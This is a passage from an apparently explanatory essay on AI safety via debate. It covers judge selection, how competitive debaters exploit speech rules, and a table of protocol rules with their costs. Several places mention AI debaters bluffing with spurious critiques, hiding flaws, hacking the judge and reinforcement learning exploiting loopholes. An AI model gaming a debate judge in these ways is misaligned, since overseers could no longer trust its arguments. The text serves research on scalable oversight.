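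The quality of judging may therefore matter more than the number of judges. Barnes and Christiano got poor verdicts from online workers, partly because some weren't paying attention. They then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they would still need the debate.

The detective study suggests having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide. Such a checklist might prompt the judge in the pump debate to check the map of the mains. In the study, judges who explained their verdicts in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But the study did not test the checklist, and people who were already good at the task may simply have paid more attention to physical evidence.

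### What competitive debaters do to rules

American policy debate, in which two teams of two debate a policy proposal, shows how people adapt to rules like these when they train for years to win. In the high-school version that *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes, each team gets 26 minutes of speeches.

Debaters responded to the time limit by talking faster. Many speak at about 300 words a minute, roughly twice the speed of ordinary conversation. Judges in policy debate tend to treat an unanswered argument as conceded. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) included the same rule in its instructions for AI judges.

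Together, speed and this rule favor short claims. At 300 words a minute, one of the 20-word claims about the pump would take four seconds to say, and its 60-word refutation would take twelve. An eight-minute speech could fit 120 such claims, but a five-minute rebuttal could fit only 25 refutations. Real debaters reduce this imbalance by grouping similar arguments and answering them together, but they still prioritize answering every argument over giving good explanations.

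Policy debate also bans new arguments in the final four speeches and gives the last speech to the side proposing the policy. The opposing team therefore makes two speeches separated only by three minutes of cross-examination, and the proposing team then has five minutes to answer 13 minutes of material. Fixing the last-mover advantage created an imbalance in the middle of the debate, even though both teams have the same total time.

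Schools adopted other formats partly in reaction to all this. Lincoln-Douglas debate, with one speaker on each side, became a national high-school event around 1980. Public forum debate followed in 2002 and was meant to be easy for judges without debate experience to follow. Elasky, who competed in Lincoln-Douglas, says that it and policy debate are now under the most competitive pressure. He says that almost the only rules left are the two sides, the speech times and the topic, and that debaters often avoid even the topic. If so, Lincoln-Douglas began as a slower alternative but developed much the same problems.

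In the same discussion, the former champion David Africa says that debaters pick up empty phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them. Africa and Elasky both think competitive debate can teach AI researchers more about how debate fails than about which rules to use. Elasky also points out that competitive debate requires each side to present its whole case early, which excludes arguments too long to write down. The post's author replies that such failures are a reason to refine the rules. The history of Lincoln-Douglas suggests that the rules have to be refined for as long as the debaters keep improving, and reinforcement learning finds loopholes much faster than students do.

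| Rule | What it reduces | What it leaves | Cost to the honest side | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal word limit | Winning by writing more | Claims shorter than their refutations | Less room to explain | Helped in training at up to 150 words |
| Equal compute | Unequal drafting and searching | Flaws harder to find than to hide | May be unable to check hard solutions | Common in experiments that use two copies of one model |
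| Length-corrected score | Preference for longer text | Unanswered claims under equal limits | Marks down necessary explanation | Tested on single answers |
| Charge for each extra round | Endless repetition | Delay that confuses the judge | Deep flaws may not be worth pursuing | Proposed, with no size given |
| Simultaneous closing statements | Tailoring the last speech to the opponent's | Attacks saved for the end | Cannot answer the opponent's closing | Proposed as a remedy for judge hacking |
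| No new arguments late on | Surprise attacks in the final turn | Judges who miss a breach | Loses flaws it finds late | Long used in policy debate |
| Penalty for spurious critiques | Bluffing that the proposer can expose | Bluffs the judge believes | Makes subtle objections risky | Proposed |
| One disputed claim decides | Winning by number of claims | Flaws nobody can locate | Must find the false claim | Small experiments with people |
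| Cross-examining an earlier copy | Shifting meanings | Evasive answers | Careless answers count against it | Small experiments with people |
| Several judges | Random mistakes | Mistakes the judges share | Loses more reliably when most judges are wrong | Small gains at best in tests of AI judges |
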